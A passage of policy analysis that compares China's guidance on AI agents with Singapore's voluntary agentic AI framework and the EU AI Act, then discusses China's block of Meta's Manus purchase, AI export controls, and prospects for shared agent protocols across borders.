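Twelve days after the Agent Opinions, Singapore's technology and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), published the current version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding but was not written with agents in mind. It applies to agents that are AI systems used for a purpose the law regulates.

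| | Agent Opinions | Singapore's framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the level of risk | Regulators in sensitive sectors, mostly companies elsewhere | The organisation that deploys the agent | Lawmakers list high-risk uses, and providers classify their systems against the list |
| Human approval | Three classes of decision, with nothing yet assigned to them | Checkpoints for actions such as high-stakes or irreversible ones | People must be able to oversee and stop high-risk systems, but needn't approve every action |
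| Testing before use | Possible in sensitive sectors, with no set content | Recommended: accuracy, compliance with policies and use of tools | Required for high-risk systems, though providers often do the assessment themselves |
| Penalties | None | None | Up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and up to €15 million or 3 percent for most other breaches |

IMDA's advice is the most useful of the three for someone designing an agent. It bases risk on what the agent can do, whether anyone can reverse its actions and how much it decides alone. Under that test, an office agent that can permanently delete a firm's only copies of its contracts needs a human checkpoint. The Agent Opinions list office work as an example of low risk. The EU's list of high-risk uses wouldn't normally include this agent either, though it does include one that screens job applicants.

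IMDA also addresses users who approve everything. It suggests monitoring how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond. An employee who approves 400 actions in a row, each within two seconds, is probably acting out of habit rather than checking them. The three Chinese agencies give users the final say but suggest no way to find out whether users exercise it.

Singapore's approach is weak because the deploying organisation rates its own agent's risk and faces no fine under the framework if it gets the rating wrong. A travel company that earns commission has the same reason to underestimate risk in Singapore as in Beijing. The EU's penalties give companies a much stronger reason to be careful, but only for uses the AI Act covers, and most ordinary AI travel agents would face little more than a duty to disclose that they are AI. The original law scheduled most of the duties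 for high-risk systems to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying some until as late as December 2027.

Like the EU law, China's guidance gives the state a role in deciding which uses are risky, and like Singapore's, it has no penalties. The similarity to the EU will probably last longer, because Chinese ministries can add penalties through a departmental rule but have shown no sign of letting a hospital grade the risk of its own agent. For now, a Chinese developer could build one product for all three markets if it let customers decide which actions need approval. Tencent and Ant International, a Singapore-based payments company that grew out of China's Ant Group, both contributed case studies to IMDA's framework, so companies with Chinese roots are already helping to write foreign guidance.

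### Manus and the control of exports

China's calls for open cooperation have limits, as the case of the agent company Manus shows. According to DigiChina, a Singapore-based firm released the Manus agent in March 2025, but a Tencent-backed start-up in Wuhan had developed it. Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus. In April 2026, China's office for reviewing foreign investment blocked the purchase and ordered the parties to unwind it. The policy briefing *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* interprets this as a sign that Beijing now regards agents as strategically sensitive.

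The order shows that a company can't necessarily escape Chinese review by moving its headquarters abroad. It is also hard to carry out fully, because the parties can return shares and money but can't undo what the buyer's engineers learned if they have already studied the code. In the longer term, the order may affect founders. If they can't sell to a foreign company after starting in China, some will accept lower prices from Chinese buyers, and others will leave before they write any code.

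China can also restrict exports of the technology. Since August 2020 its catalogue of controlled exports, which require a licence, has included technology for personalised recommendations based on data analysis and for some AI interfaces that interact with users. Officials added these entries while the United States was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, but they could also apply to parts of an agent that learns its user's preferences and talks to them.

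By July 2026 the debate had extended to the models themselves. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies cites media reports that China might restrict access to its open-source models. She could not tell whether the motive was fear of unsafe AI or fear of losing valuable technology. The controls would depend on the motive. Officials worried about safety would want to test a model before anyone in China or abroad could download it, while officials worried about losing technology might let Chinese companies use the same model untested and keep it from foreigners.

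Broad export controls would damage China's diplomacy. Schaefer argues that the worldwide popularity of China's open models gives it a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology, and she took Xi's conference speech as a sign that he isn't ready to give up that chance. A government that builds public services on a Chinese model will worry if Beijing can withhold the next version. China can more easily pursue both aims by releasing ordinary models freely and restricting only the most capable ones and the sale of the companies that make them. That would fit the Manus order and leave most foreign users of Chinese agents unaffected.

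### Shared protocols or separate ecosystems

Chinese and foreign agents could come to share safety protocols, such as tests and ways to report or stop a faulty agent, or they could develop into two ecosystems whose agents can barely communicate with each other.

The best evidence for sharing comes from engineers and companies. The researchers in Beijing who proposed an architecture for connecting agents think Google's Agent2Agent protocol could carry messages between the agents, and they took their draft to an international body. IMDA lists a payment protocol from Alipay alongside ones from OpenAI and Google. The main evidence from governments is the September agreement on AI incidents and Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods.

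The evidence for separation is mostly political. China may make its identity codes for agents mandatory, and the Agent Opinions favour domestic operating systems. The Manus order limits foreign ownership. Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" on the day he praised the military agreement. New American restrictions on AI chips are also straining relations, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they are still allowed to buy, as China tries to develop its own.

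The use of different chips is weaker evidence of separation than it seems, though, because an agent running on a Huawei chip can send the same message as one running on an Nvidia chip. Identity and data rules are much more likely to stop two agents from working together.

Suppose the traveller from Beijing asks her AI travel agent to book a hotel in Singapore. If the hotel's agent uses a different message format, software can translate. China's 2024 rules on cross-border data exempt information needed for a hotel booking from the main export procedures, so sending her passport details needn't be an obstacle either. The exemption wouldn't cover everything else her agent has stored about her. Authentication is the hardest step, because her agent may have to check the hotel agent's credential against a register that the hotel has never joined, and the hotel has no obvious reason to trust a Chinese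 register.

A large travel or payment company could solve this by acting as a gateway. It would register with the Chinese system, check foreign hotels itself and vouch for each side to the other. An arrangement like this is more likely than either a single worldwide network or a complete split, because companies can earn money from it without waiting for a treaty. The gateways would also have considerable power over which foreign businesses Chinese agents can reach.

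Shared safety protocols will probably take longer than common message formats. A Chinese agent and a Singapore hotel's agent need only a common format to agree on the price of a room. If the Chinese agent then starts booking hundreds of rooms by mistake, the hotel can block it, but someone in China has to shut it down. The hotel therefore needs a contact who will answer and has the authority to act, and nobody has yet announced one for commercial agents.
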